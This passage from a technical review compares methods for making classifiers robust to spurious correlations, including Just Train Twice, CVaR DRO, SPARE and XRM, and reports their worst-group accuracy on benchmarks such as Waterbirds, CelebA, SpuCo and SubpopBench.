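On Waterbirds, repeating the errors changes the proportions of all four groups. With 100 copies of each of the 257 errors, waterbirds on land grow from 1.2% to about 16% of the training set, and landbirds on land shrink from 73% to about 13%. About 75% of the waterbirds and 64% of the landbirds now appear on water, compared with 95% and 5% before. The background is now a weak clue to the type of bird, so the second model benefits more from learning features of the birds.

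The waterbirds on water contribute to this balance. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They attribute the drop to the rarity of the waterbird label. The changed proportions may also have contributed. If the number of copies stayed at 100, only about 18% of the waterbirds would have a water background, compared with 64% of the landbirds, so the second model could learn to associate water with landbirds.

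Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to upweight exactly the conflicting examples, as a perfect detector of them would allow. Worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the 86.7% and 81.1% of Just Train Twice. They define the conflicting examples in CelebA as blond men and dark-haired women, and accuracy was low there because 98% of these examples are dark-haired women, who were already the largest group.

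Worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a ranking finds conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice missed half of the conflicting examples and filled most of its error set with aligned pictures, yet it did better than upweighting exactly the conflicting examples. The comparison would change if each group could have its own weight. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled equally from all four groups, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Equal sampling is not always best, however. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, below the 66.4% of their ERM model.

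### Swapping the examples

If retraining depends on the proportions of the groups in the error set, the particular pictures should matter little. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

The test is less informative for waterbirds on land, because the error set already contained 49 of the 56 and a swap could change few of them. A swap could replace most of the error set's 136 waterbirds on water, since there were 921 others to choose from, and many of its 68 landbirds on water. For these two groups, at least, it made almost no difference whether the extra copies used to train the second model were of pictures that the first model had misclassified.

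A second test kept only the numbers of aligned and conflicting pictures the same. Replacing the conflicting pictures with random conflicting ones lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, but replacing the aligned pictures with random aligned ones lowered it a lot. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the particular aligned pictures matter, though they mention that a change in the balance of labels may have caused the drop.

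The balance of labels is the more likely explanation. About 97% of the aligned pictures in the error set are waterbirds, whereas 77% of all aligned pictures in the training data are landbirds. Random replacement would therefore swap roughly a hundred waterbirds for landbirds in forests, which need no extra weight. In the first test, which kept both the labels and the backgrounds, the choice of pictures hardly mattered.

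*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different detector, which selects examples by how strongly a trained model reacts to a disturbance of the input. On Waterbirds, the detector flagged about twice as many pictures as there are in the two small groups, but retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The report's explanation is that extra weight on a correctly classified picture from a large group does little harm, so recall matters more than precision. The evidence is one run on one data set.

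### Inspecting the error set by hand

The swap test shows that a picture can be useful for retraining without helping a person who looks at it learn why the model fails. Of the 257 pictures in the Waterbirds error set, 136 would show a waterbird in front of water. A person who did not already suspect the background would find no obvious pattern in them, and might conclude that the model had trouble with waterbirds in general. On MultiNLI, a random sample of 100 errors would contain about three pairs in which a negation word points to the wrong label.

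Some of the first model's apparent errors are correct predictions on mislabeled examples. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports such examples in the error set for MultiNLI and finds that removing outliers before the second training run can improve the result.

The group breakdown helps explain the Waterbirds errors, but it requires labels for the cue that an inspector is trying to discover. Without those labels, comparing examples with the same class label inside and outside the error set may be more useful than looking at the error set alone. The slides include such a comparison for waterbirds on water. The difference in backgrounds is only a clue to what the model uses, since the two sets could also differ in bird size or picture quality.

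The error set also records the mistakes of the reference model, which nobody intends to deploy. That model misclassified about 13% of the waterbirds on water in the training set, while the ERM model with its own tuned settings misclassified only 3.7% of the waterbirds on water in the test set. Most of the pictures in the error set may therefore be ones that the reference model would classify correctly after further training.

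### CVaR DRO: updating the high-loss set during training

Just Train Twice chooses its error set once, before the second run begins. CVaR DRO, an older method, instead finds the highest-loss examples again at every step. It trains a model to minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss (the worst fifth if α = 0.2). It needs no group labels during training, and if α is close to the smallest group's share of the data, no group's average loss can be much higher than the CVaR.

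*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) developed algorithms that make this practical for large data sets. Liu and colleagues adapted the paper's implementation and obtained worst-group accuracies of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. All four are higher than ERM's, though by only 0.1 points on MultiNLI, and well below Just Train Twice's.

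They then tracked which examples had the highest loss as training went on:

- On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the high-loss set, compared with 19% of the fixed error set. At some points the high-loss set contained as few as 20% of them.
- On CelebA, blond men were slightly more common in the high-loss set than in the fixed error set, but the best value of α was so small (0.00852) that the set included only 13% of them.
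- On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the high-loss set fell steadily during training.

The changes on Waterbirds are what we would expect if giving examples extra weight removes them from the high-loss set. Extra weight on waterbirds on land lowers their loss, so other examples replace them in the set. Without the extra weight, their loss can rise again. More generally, high loss points to conflicting examples only while the model relies on the cue. As the model improves, the remaining high-loss examples are increasingly ones that are difficult for other reasons.

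An experiment with Just Train Twice supports this. Liu and colleagues replaced the error set with the second model's current errors at regular intervals and retuned the settings for each interval.

| Passes between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates did considerable harm, although results did not improve steadily as the interval between updates grew. Updating the set every 50 passes gave a slightly higher worst-group accuracy than keeping it fixed (86.7%), so the set can change during training if it stays the same for long enough between updates. The experiment covers only Waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues leave why a fixed set works better to future research.

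### Group labels in the validation set

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in either training run, but it uses them to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues trained models with several values of T, λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, then kept the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set held out for this purpose. Computing that accuracy required a group label for every validation example.

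Choosing the settings by average accuracy instead removed most of the benefit. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for both ways of choosing.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
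| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than an ERM model tuned with group labels (72.6% and 47.2%). Choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and more passes through the data, and under these conditions a network fits its rare training examples individually.

The validation set can be small. The full Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of them and 76.0% with a twentieth. A twentieth contains only about seven waterbirds on land, so one more error changes that group's measured accuracy by about 15 points. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 pictures) was still enough to reach a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%.

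Knowing which labels to collect is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the number needed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users must know the spurious correlations to define the groups, which may be difficult in real applications. Later researchers have tried to remove this requirement, with mixed success. The requirement affects the ranking as well as the retraining, because T determines when the reference model stops training and so which examples it misclassifies. Someone who does not know the cue can still rank the training examples by loss after 20, 60 or 100 passes, but cannot use worst-group accuracy to choose among the three rankings.

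## Reference models that memorize their training data

A ranking taken after 20, 60 or 100 passes through the data depends on how far the reference model has fit the conflicting examples. Researchers use "overfitting" for two different outcomes that have opposite effects on the ranking. A model that overfits to the spurious cue applies it to every example, so its loss is low on aligned examples and high on conflicting ones, and the ranking separates them well. A model that overfits to individual examples has memorized them, so its loss is close to zero on the whole training set and there is little difference in loss to rank by.

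Papers with the same aim can appear to disagree because they use "overfit" in two ways. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, want a reference model that overfits to the cue. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, criticize reference models for overfitting to the examples that conflict with the cue.

A single network can both rely on a spurious cue and memorize the training examples that contradict it. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial data with a core feature that always matched the label and an easier cue that matched it 90% of the time. With only these two features, the model learned the cue first and then the core feature, because nothing else could explain the remaining 10%. When they added random noise that was different for every example, the model used the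 noise to memorize the exceptions instead. Its training loss reached zero, so training no longer pushed it to learn the core feature, and it misclassified new examples where the cue conflicted with the label.

They also prove a version of this for a linear model with a very large training set, many noise features and a strong cue. In the limit, the model classifies every training example correctly but gives every new example the label that the cue points to. It therefore misclassifies exactly the new examples on which the cue is wrong, but makes no training errors that could reveal the cue.

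### Why early stopping is not enough

Hu and colleagues looked for memorization in two common kinds of reference model, one trained by ERM and one with generalized cross-entropy. They used CelebA, where the label was smiling and the cues were gender and age, and UrbanCars, where the cues were the background and an accompanying object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Each training set had 8,000 images, and each cue matched the label in 95% of them.

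Over 30 passes, the training error of both models fell in every group, including the conflicting ones. The ERM model's training error on conflicting CelebA images was close to zero by the end. But ERM models relied on the cues for new images, with an accuracy of 98.3% on aligned CelebA test images and 68.5% on conflicting ones.

Stopping training after one or two passes avoids most of the memorization, but the model has not fully learned the cues by then and still misclassifies some aligned images. Even a low error rate on aligned images matters because there are so many of them. If the two cues vary independently, about 7,220 of the 8,000 images align with both and 780 conflict with at least one. A 10% error rate on the aligned images would put 722 of them in the error set, almost as many as the 780 conflicting images.

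### Keeping conflicting examples out of training

Hu and colleagues therefore train the reference model for longer, but after each pass they halve the weight of every example it misclassifies. An example misclassified after each of five passes has 1/32 of its original weight, so memorizing it would barely reduce the training loss. They skip the halving for any class with a high error rate, since the model may not have learned that class yet. The second model uses the inverse weights, so the same example gets 32 times its original weight, before a final adjustment that gives each class the same total weight.

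With this method, the reference model's training error on conflicting images stayed high. Its accuracy on conflicting test images was only slightly lower than the ERM model's (65.5% against 68.5% on CelebA). The two models therefore relied on the cues to a similar degree, and differed mainly in that the ERM model had memorized the conflicting training images.

Worst-group accuracy on the smiling task rose from 36.0% with ERM to 58.7%, while the average over the groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.2% to 48.5%. The comparison with other methods is less informative, because better-tuned competitors might have done much better. Group DRO, which had the true group labels, reached only 37.9% on the smiling task and 20.8% on UrbanCars, as one would expect if its network had memorized the training set.

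Lee and colleagues go further and remove suspected conflicting examples from the reference model's training set. They first tested the idea with known conflicting examples, which made up 1% of each data set. Using *Learning from Failure* with ordinary cross-entropy, they varied the reference model's training data but trained the second network on all the data. BFFHQ consists of faces labelled young or old, with gender as the cue. In Dogs & Cats, the cue is colour. The table shows the second network's accuracy, in percent, on test data without the correlation.

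| Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48 | 62.10 | 53.10 |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87 | 73.96 | 71.00 |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58 | 79.36 | 79.22 |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75 | 75.88 | 63.86 |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21 | 69.12 | 60.78 |

Removing four-fifths of the conflicting examples raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points, even though these examples made up less than 1% of the data. Removing aligned examples as well cancelled much of the gain, because the reference model needs them to learn the cue.

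When they have no labels for the cue, Lee and colleagues train five networks for 1,000 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the main training. They discard an example if at least three of the five give its recorded label a probability below 0.99. They use several networks because a cue such as gender has many visible features, and heat maps showed that networks with different starting weights relied on different features, such as the lips or the hairstyle.

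The vote worked almost perfectly on Colored MNIST, where it kept 99.96% of the aligned examples but only 1.42% of the conflicting ones. It was less reliable on photographs. It kept 92% of the aligned and 24% of the conflicting examples on BFFHQ, and about half of the conflicting ones on the six-action data set from *Learning from Failure*.

Adding this step to *Learning from Failure* raised accuracy from 76.81% to 81.17% on Colored MNIST and from 69.24% to 75.08% on BFFHQ. With 5% conflicting examples on BFFHQ, *Learning from Failure* alone reached 79.80%, which is worse than the 82.88% from ordinary training, but the combination reached 85.48%. All these figures are the best test accuracy at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

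### Averaging scores over the whole of training

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, train two reference networks together. At each step, they check whether each network gives an example's recorded label a probability above a threshold:

- If both networks do, both train on the example as usual.
- If neither does, neither trains on it.
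- If only one does, that network has probably memorized the example, so it takes a training step in the opposite direction to raise its loss.

An example's score is one minus the probability that the networks give to its recorded label, averaged over the two networks and all passes. An example with a high loss early on keeps a fairly high score even if the networks memorize it later, so the method doesn't require choosing a stopping point.

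Zhao and colleagues used average precision to measure the quality of the ranking itself, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. Average precision summarizes, over all possible cut-offs, the share of top-ranked examples that are conflicting. A random ranking would score about 2% on their Colored MNIST data and 1% on their version of CelebA, because those are the shares of conflicting examples in the two sets.

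| Source of the ranking | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM model after training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| ERM model stopped early, as in Just Train Twice | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| ERM model, averaged over passes | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, after training | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, averaged over passes | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One network trained only on confident examples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
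| Two networks, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

Memorization makes the ranking worse, but even the fully trained ERM model did far better than chance. Averaging over passes worked about as well as early stopping for ERM, and it greatly improved generalized cross-entropy on Colored MNIST. On CelebA, even the best ranking was far from pure. The method also replaces one setting with another, a probability threshold that Zhao and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.9 depending on the data set.

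### SPARE: clustering early outputs

A different response is to keep the early model but sort its outputs more carefully. SPARE, the method in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), trains a network for one or two passes, clusters each class's examples by the network's outputs, and samples from the small clusters more often when training the final model.

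SPARE clusters within each class, so it compares waterbirds only with other waterbirds. This avoids a problem with Just Train Twice, whose error set contained many waterbirds on water because the waterbird label is rare. With more than two labels, the outputs also contain information that the loss leaves out. If a network mistakes a red 7 for a 3 and a green 7 for a 5, the two images can have the same loss, but their outputs differ, so clustering can separate them.

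Yang and colleagues support the method with a proof for a two-layer network. Early in training, the cue's contribution to the output grows with the product of its squared strength and how many more examples have the cue in one class than in the other. For two classes of equal size, this gives a condition of the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's. A later phase of training depends on how much each feature varies relative to its strength. If the cue varies much less than the core feature by this measure, the output for most examples depends almost entirely on the cue.

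SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds, 90.3% on CelebA and 76.9% on UrbanCars, compared with 83.1%, 81.5% and 55.8% for Just Train Twice. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's clusters with the upweighting from Just Train Twice, accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%. So about three of the 8.5 points gained on Waterbirds came from the clusters, and more than five came from the way SPARE samples from them. Yang and colleagues also used group labels in the validation set to choose when to cluster.

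They tested SPARE without such labels on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious cue. They inspected the clusters at a few early points in training and noticed that the network mistook many frogs for insects. The clusters for the insect class suggested that this happened because the network had learned to use green leaves as a cue for insects.

They labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE raised accuracy on the rare group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the percentages reported for this group are multiples of 1/26, so it may contain only 26 test pictures, which would make the improvement three pictures. The discovery of the leaves is more interesting than the gain, because a person found a cue that nobody had specified in advance.

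### Held-out scoring and XRM

All of these methods score examples with a model that was trained on them. Held-out scoring instead uses a model that was not trained on the example and so cannot have memorized it. The simplest version splits the data in half, trains a network on each half, and scores each example with the network trained on the other half.

Training on half the data usually leaves enough examples to learn an easy cue. When Hu and colleagues trained on half of their data instead of all of it, accuracy on aligned test images rose from 98.4% to 99.2% on CelebA, though it fell from 92.4% to 86.0% on UrbanCars. But each network also has fewer examples of everything else. An unusual bird may have a high held-out loss because the other half contained nothing like it, even if its background is typical.

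Bayat and colleagues define an example's memorization score as the probability the model gives the example's label when trained on that example, minus the probability when trained without it. They estimate that an ERM model memorized the two small groups of Waterbirds more than the large ones.

Held-out scores from ordinary networks would still miss many conflicting examples, because the networks partly learn the core feature. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, note that an ERM model classifies about 62% of the worst group of Waterbirds test pictures correctly. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), makes the two networks more biased:

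1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks.
2. Train each network on its own half of the data.
3. During training, compare each label with the prediction of the network that does not train on that example. If they differ, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that increases with the network's confidence.
4. After training, flag every example that either network misclassifies according to the original label.

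With K possible labels and a held-out prediction of probability p, the chance of replacing the label is

(p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1).

For two labels this is 2p − 1, which is zero for a pure guess and 0.9 for a probability of 0.95. If the network that has not seen the gull in the bamboo forest gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95, the gull's label will probably change to "landbird", and the other network will train on it as another landbird in a forest. Even if that network memorizes the picture, it will memorize it with the label that matches the cue.

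Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end of training, so they need no group labels to make this choice. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels were in the two small groups. The number of changed labels levelled off, so the stopping point mattered little. Both the split and the label changes were necessary for good results.

### Memorization-aware training

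Instead of sorting examples into groups, Bayat and colleagues use the held-out probabilities directly. Their method, memorization-aware training, has three steps:

1. Obtain a held-out probability for each label from the XRM networks.
2. Adjust these probabilities according to how often each held-out prediction goes with each recorded label.
3. Train a new network with cross-entropy, adding the logarithm of the adjusted probabilities to its outputs.

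Suppose the adjusted probabilities for any picture with a forest background are 0.98 for "landbird" and 0.02 for "waterbird". An untrained network then starts with a loss of 0.02 on the sparrow in a forest and 3.91 on the gull in a forest. Fazla and Hashemi's later core network uses the same kind of addition, and it also has to learn features of the bird to reduce its loss on the gull.

The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, for methods that use no group labels in training or validation and for group DRO with human group labels in both.

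| Data set | ERM | Group DRO with XRM groups | Memorization-aware training | Group DRO with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 72.2 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

Held-out scoring matched or nearly matched human labels on the first three data sets. On CivilComments, memorization-aware training beat ERM by less than one point, though it reached 74.0% when Bayat and colleagues used validation group labels to choose the model. The two methods' results are not independent evidence, since both methods rely on the XRM networks.

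How well the XRM groups work also depends on how the second stage uses them. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded data until all groups were the same size, the XRM groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% for human labels.

### When the easier feature is the core feature

Held-out scoring removes memorization but does not establish that the feature the networks rely on is spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two pairs of Colored MNIST versions. The training data are statistically identical within each pair, but the core feature is the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. Colour is easier to learn than shape. The table shows test accuracy after ERM and after group DRO with XRM groups.

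| Agreement with the label in training | Core feature | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helped when shape was the core feature and did serious harm when colour was. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method could tell from them alone which feature is core, and someone has to decide what the task is about.

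Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, which has no cue labels. Among the held-out images that the networks classified correctly, the aeroplanes were mostly in blue skies and the deer were mostly in green landscapes. The misclassified aeroplanes and deer were less typical. This contrast suggests a background cue, but unusual pictures can be hard to classify for other reasons. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, treats confident held-out errors as signs that a network has memorized a wrong label.

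### Blurring the images after training

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* takes the opposite approach and uses memorization as the signal. Its premise is that a rule shared by thousands of pictures should survive a disturbance of the input, whereas a fit to one picture is fragile. The test needs only a fully trained model. It blurs each training picture and flags the ones whose predicted label changes. The blur spans 21 pixels, about a tenth of the picture's width, which removes fine detail but leaves the main shapes and colours.

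The flags for Waterbirds were as follows. The last column comes from multiplying the rates by the group sizes.

| Group | Training pictures | Share flagged | Approximate number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 37 |

Of the 462 flagged pictures, 169 were conflicting, which is 37% of the flagged set and 70% of all conflicting pictures. The error set of Just Train Twice contained about 117 conflicting pictures out of 257, so the blur flagged more conflicting pictures, but they made up a somewhat smaller share of its selection. The comparison is rough because the reference models differed.

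The flagged and unflagged pictures of each class formed four groups, and the second model was trained on equal samples from each. Worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used in the same way. Most of the improvement over ERM was on waterbirds on land. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with the true groups.

The experiment was a single run on one data set with one size of blur, and it did not compare the method with published ones under matched conditions. Preliminary checks suggested that the flags separate the groups less well earlier in training, but the paper gives no systematic results on this.

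Something other than memorization may also cause the flags. A model might correctly recognise the gull in the bamboo forest by its bill. Blurring would remove the bill and leave the forest, so the prediction could change to "landbird" even though the model had learned the core feature. Blurring conflicting pictures that the model classifies correctly but was not trained on would test this. If those predictions changed just as often, memorization could not be the reason.

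Choosing blur also involves a guess about the cue. A stretch of water is still visible after blurring, so predictions based on it tend to stay the same. If the cue were a photographer's signature, the blur would erase it, and the test could flag the aligned pictures instead.

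## Benchmark retests and the hidden use of group labels

Most of the accuracies so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each with their own way of preparing data and choosing settings. Later studies reran many of these methods under common rules and often found a smaller advantage over ERM. Some methods that use no group labels in training also turned out to depend on them at other stages.

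### SpuCo and a stronger ERM baseline

*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCo, a software package that includes ERM, Just Train Twice, SPARE, group DRO and several other methods. Two of the paper's five authors also developed SPARE, so its results for SPARE are not fully independent.

They first repeated the Waterbirds experiments with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for plain ERM, 74.9% for ERM with data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), and 80.1% for their best ERM model. Just Train Twice reached 83.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Its advantage over the best ERM model was about three points, whereas Liu and colleagues had found a 14-point advantage over ERM.

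Joshi and colleagues attribute the weak ERM results in earlier work to training without augmentation or early stopping. But they used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose when to stop, so even their best ERM model depended on group labels.

All these results also depend on pretraining. When the networks started from random weights, no method did notably better on Waterbirds than guessing. Even sampling equally from the four true groups gave a worst-group accuracy of only 50.8%. A high score on Waterbirds may therefore mean that a method makes better use of bird features the network already had, without helping it learn new ones.

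### Cues that are harder to learn

SpuCo includes an artificial data set, SpuCoMNIST, that varies how easy the cue is to learn. It sorts handwritten digits into five classes and adds a coloured background patch to each image. In each class, 99.5% of the training images have that class's colour. A larger patch makes the colour easier to learn, and more variation in where the coloured pixels appear makes it harder. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations for Just Train Twice.

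| Cue | ERM | Just Train Twice | Equal sampling from true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.0 | 76.4 ± 6.1 | 76.8 |
| Medium patch | 66.0 | 65.0 ± 18.4 | 92.9 |
| Small patch | 97.0 | 94.8 ± 1.0 | 95.8 |
| Low variation | 44.6 | 82.7 ± 7.8 | 86.3 |
| Medium variation | 44.3 | 75.1 ± 24.2 | 92.9 |
| High variation | 86.4 | 32.5 ± 43.7 | 92.2 |

Just Train Twice nearly matched equal sampling when the patch was large, but did no better than ERM when the patch was medium-sized. With high variation, it did far worse than ERM on average. Its standard deviation was 43.7 points because some runs failed almost completely while others did well.

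Joshi and colleagues explain that a network takes longer to learn a harder cue, and that no single stopping point is late enough for it to have learned the aligned images reliably. Many of the images it misclassifies are then aligned ones, so the conflicting images do not stand out.

They also added noise to the version with the large patch. With wrong labels on 0.1% of the images, worst-group accuracy fell from 76.4% to 64.4% for Just Train Twice and from 74.8% to 56.9% for group DRO. With 20% noise on the digits, it fell to 69.0% for Just Train Twice and 67.2% for group DRO. Conflicting images make up only 0.5% of each class, so even a small share of wrong labels is large by comparison.

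*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2024 or later), a revised version of the same work, repeats the comparison on more realistic pictures. In the SpuCoSun data set, the network classifies places as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure, and the cue is an object that an image generator added to the scene. In the fast version, the object for recreational places is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn the cue.

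| Method | Worst-group accuracy, fast cue | Worst-group accuracy, slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Equal sampling from true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow cue did less harm to ERM but made Just Train Twice and SPARE less effective. Joshi and colleagues found that the two methods placed more of the conflicting pictures in the majority groups when the cue was slow, because the early network already relied partly on the core feature. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), which searches for the split of the data that a reference model is most sensitive to, did not lose accuracy with the slow cue.

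Pretraining mattered on natural photographs too. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet pictures of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, with the background as the cue. In the first version of the work, which trained networks from random weights, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 11.8% and ERM had 9.5%. In the later version, which used a larger pretrained network, Just Train Twice had 57.4% and ERM had 39.0%.

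### Four kinds of shift in SubpopBench

Every data set in SpuCo has a known spurious cue. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on a wider range of data, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. They trained more than 10,000 models on the 12 data sets in their benchmark, SubpopBench.

They describe each input by its core features x_core and an attribute a, such as the background. The probability of a label y is then a product of three factors:

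P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first factor measures the evidence from the core features, the second measures the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. Suppose a Waterbirds picture has a land background and the bird is too blurred to identify, so the first factor is 1. The second factor is 1.28 for "landbird" and 0.068 for "waterbird". Multiplying these by the shares of the two labels, 0.768 and 0.232, gives probabilities of 0.984 and 0.016, which match the imagined background-only model.

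The factors can change between training and test data in several ways, and Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test data, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.
- **Attribute imbalance:** an attribute value is rare in training whatever the label. For example, only one in twenty pictures of either type of bird might show it at night.
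- **Class imbalance:** a label is rare in training, like "waterbird".
- **Attribute generalization:** the test data contain attribute values that are missing in training, such as birds in snow when every training picture was taken in summer.

Any of these can raise a model's loss on some inputs. Ranking the training examples by loss could put night pictures and waterbirds at the top even if the model used no shortcut. The ranking could not include birds in snow, because the training set has none. Most real data sets mix several of these kinds, and even Waterbirds has the first three.

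### Loss-based methods without group labels

Yang and colleagues ran the methods under three conditions: with group labels in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent under the last condition. In that condition, they chose each model by its worst-class accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any label. "Balanced labels" means ordinary training that samples each label equally often.

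| Data set | ERM | Just Train Twice | *Learning from Failure* | CVaR DRO | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 53.0 | 60.2 | 74.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 57.3 | 48.2 | 66.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 60.4 | 13.7 | 50.2 | 74.3 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
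| Living17 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Mean of all 12 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 52.9 | 57.8 | 64.3 |

Across the 12 data sets, Just Train Twice was on average no better than ERM. It beat ERM on seven, but by less than one point on three of those. *Learning from Failure* beat ERM on only two. The results differ most from the original ones on CelebA, where Liu and colleagues reported 81.1% for Just Train Twice after tuning it with group labels. Other differences between the two experiments may also have contributed to this gap.

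The results also varied with the kind of shift:

- Under spurious correlation, the loss-based methods helped on Waterbirds, but Just Train Twice and *Learning from Failure* both did worse than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI.
- Class imbalance appears to be a large part of the problem on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, since balancing the labels raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Just Train Twice gained about 19 points there, probably because its error set contained many examples of the rarer label.
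- NICO++ and Living17 have test pictures from groups that are missing in training. All three loss-based methods did worse than ERM on NICO++, and none gained as much as a point on Living17.

Yang and colleagues report little improvement from any method under attribute imbalance. They also kept an ERM network's features and retrained only its final classifier on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, did not change under attribute imbalance, and fell by 0.4 under attribute generalization. Balancing the data while the network learned its features raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 under attribute imbalance.

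### Selecting a model by its worst class

The tuning results for Just Train Twice showed that average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model. Yang and colleagues looked for a better rule that did not need group labels. For many methods, they recorded validation scores throughout training, stopped where a given score was highest, and compared the worst-group accuracy at that point with the best available.

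On average over six data sets, stopping training based on overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points, while stopping based on worst-class accuracy lowered it by 1.8. On CheXpert, the drops were 30.9 and 0.4 points. Averaged over all methods and data sets, models chosen by worst-class accuracy were less than about 2% worse than those chosen with validation group labels.

The rule works less well when the worst group is a small part of its class. On CelebA it lost 5.0 points on average. Only about 6% of the blond people in the training set are men, so accuracy on the label "blond" mostly measures how well the model does on women.

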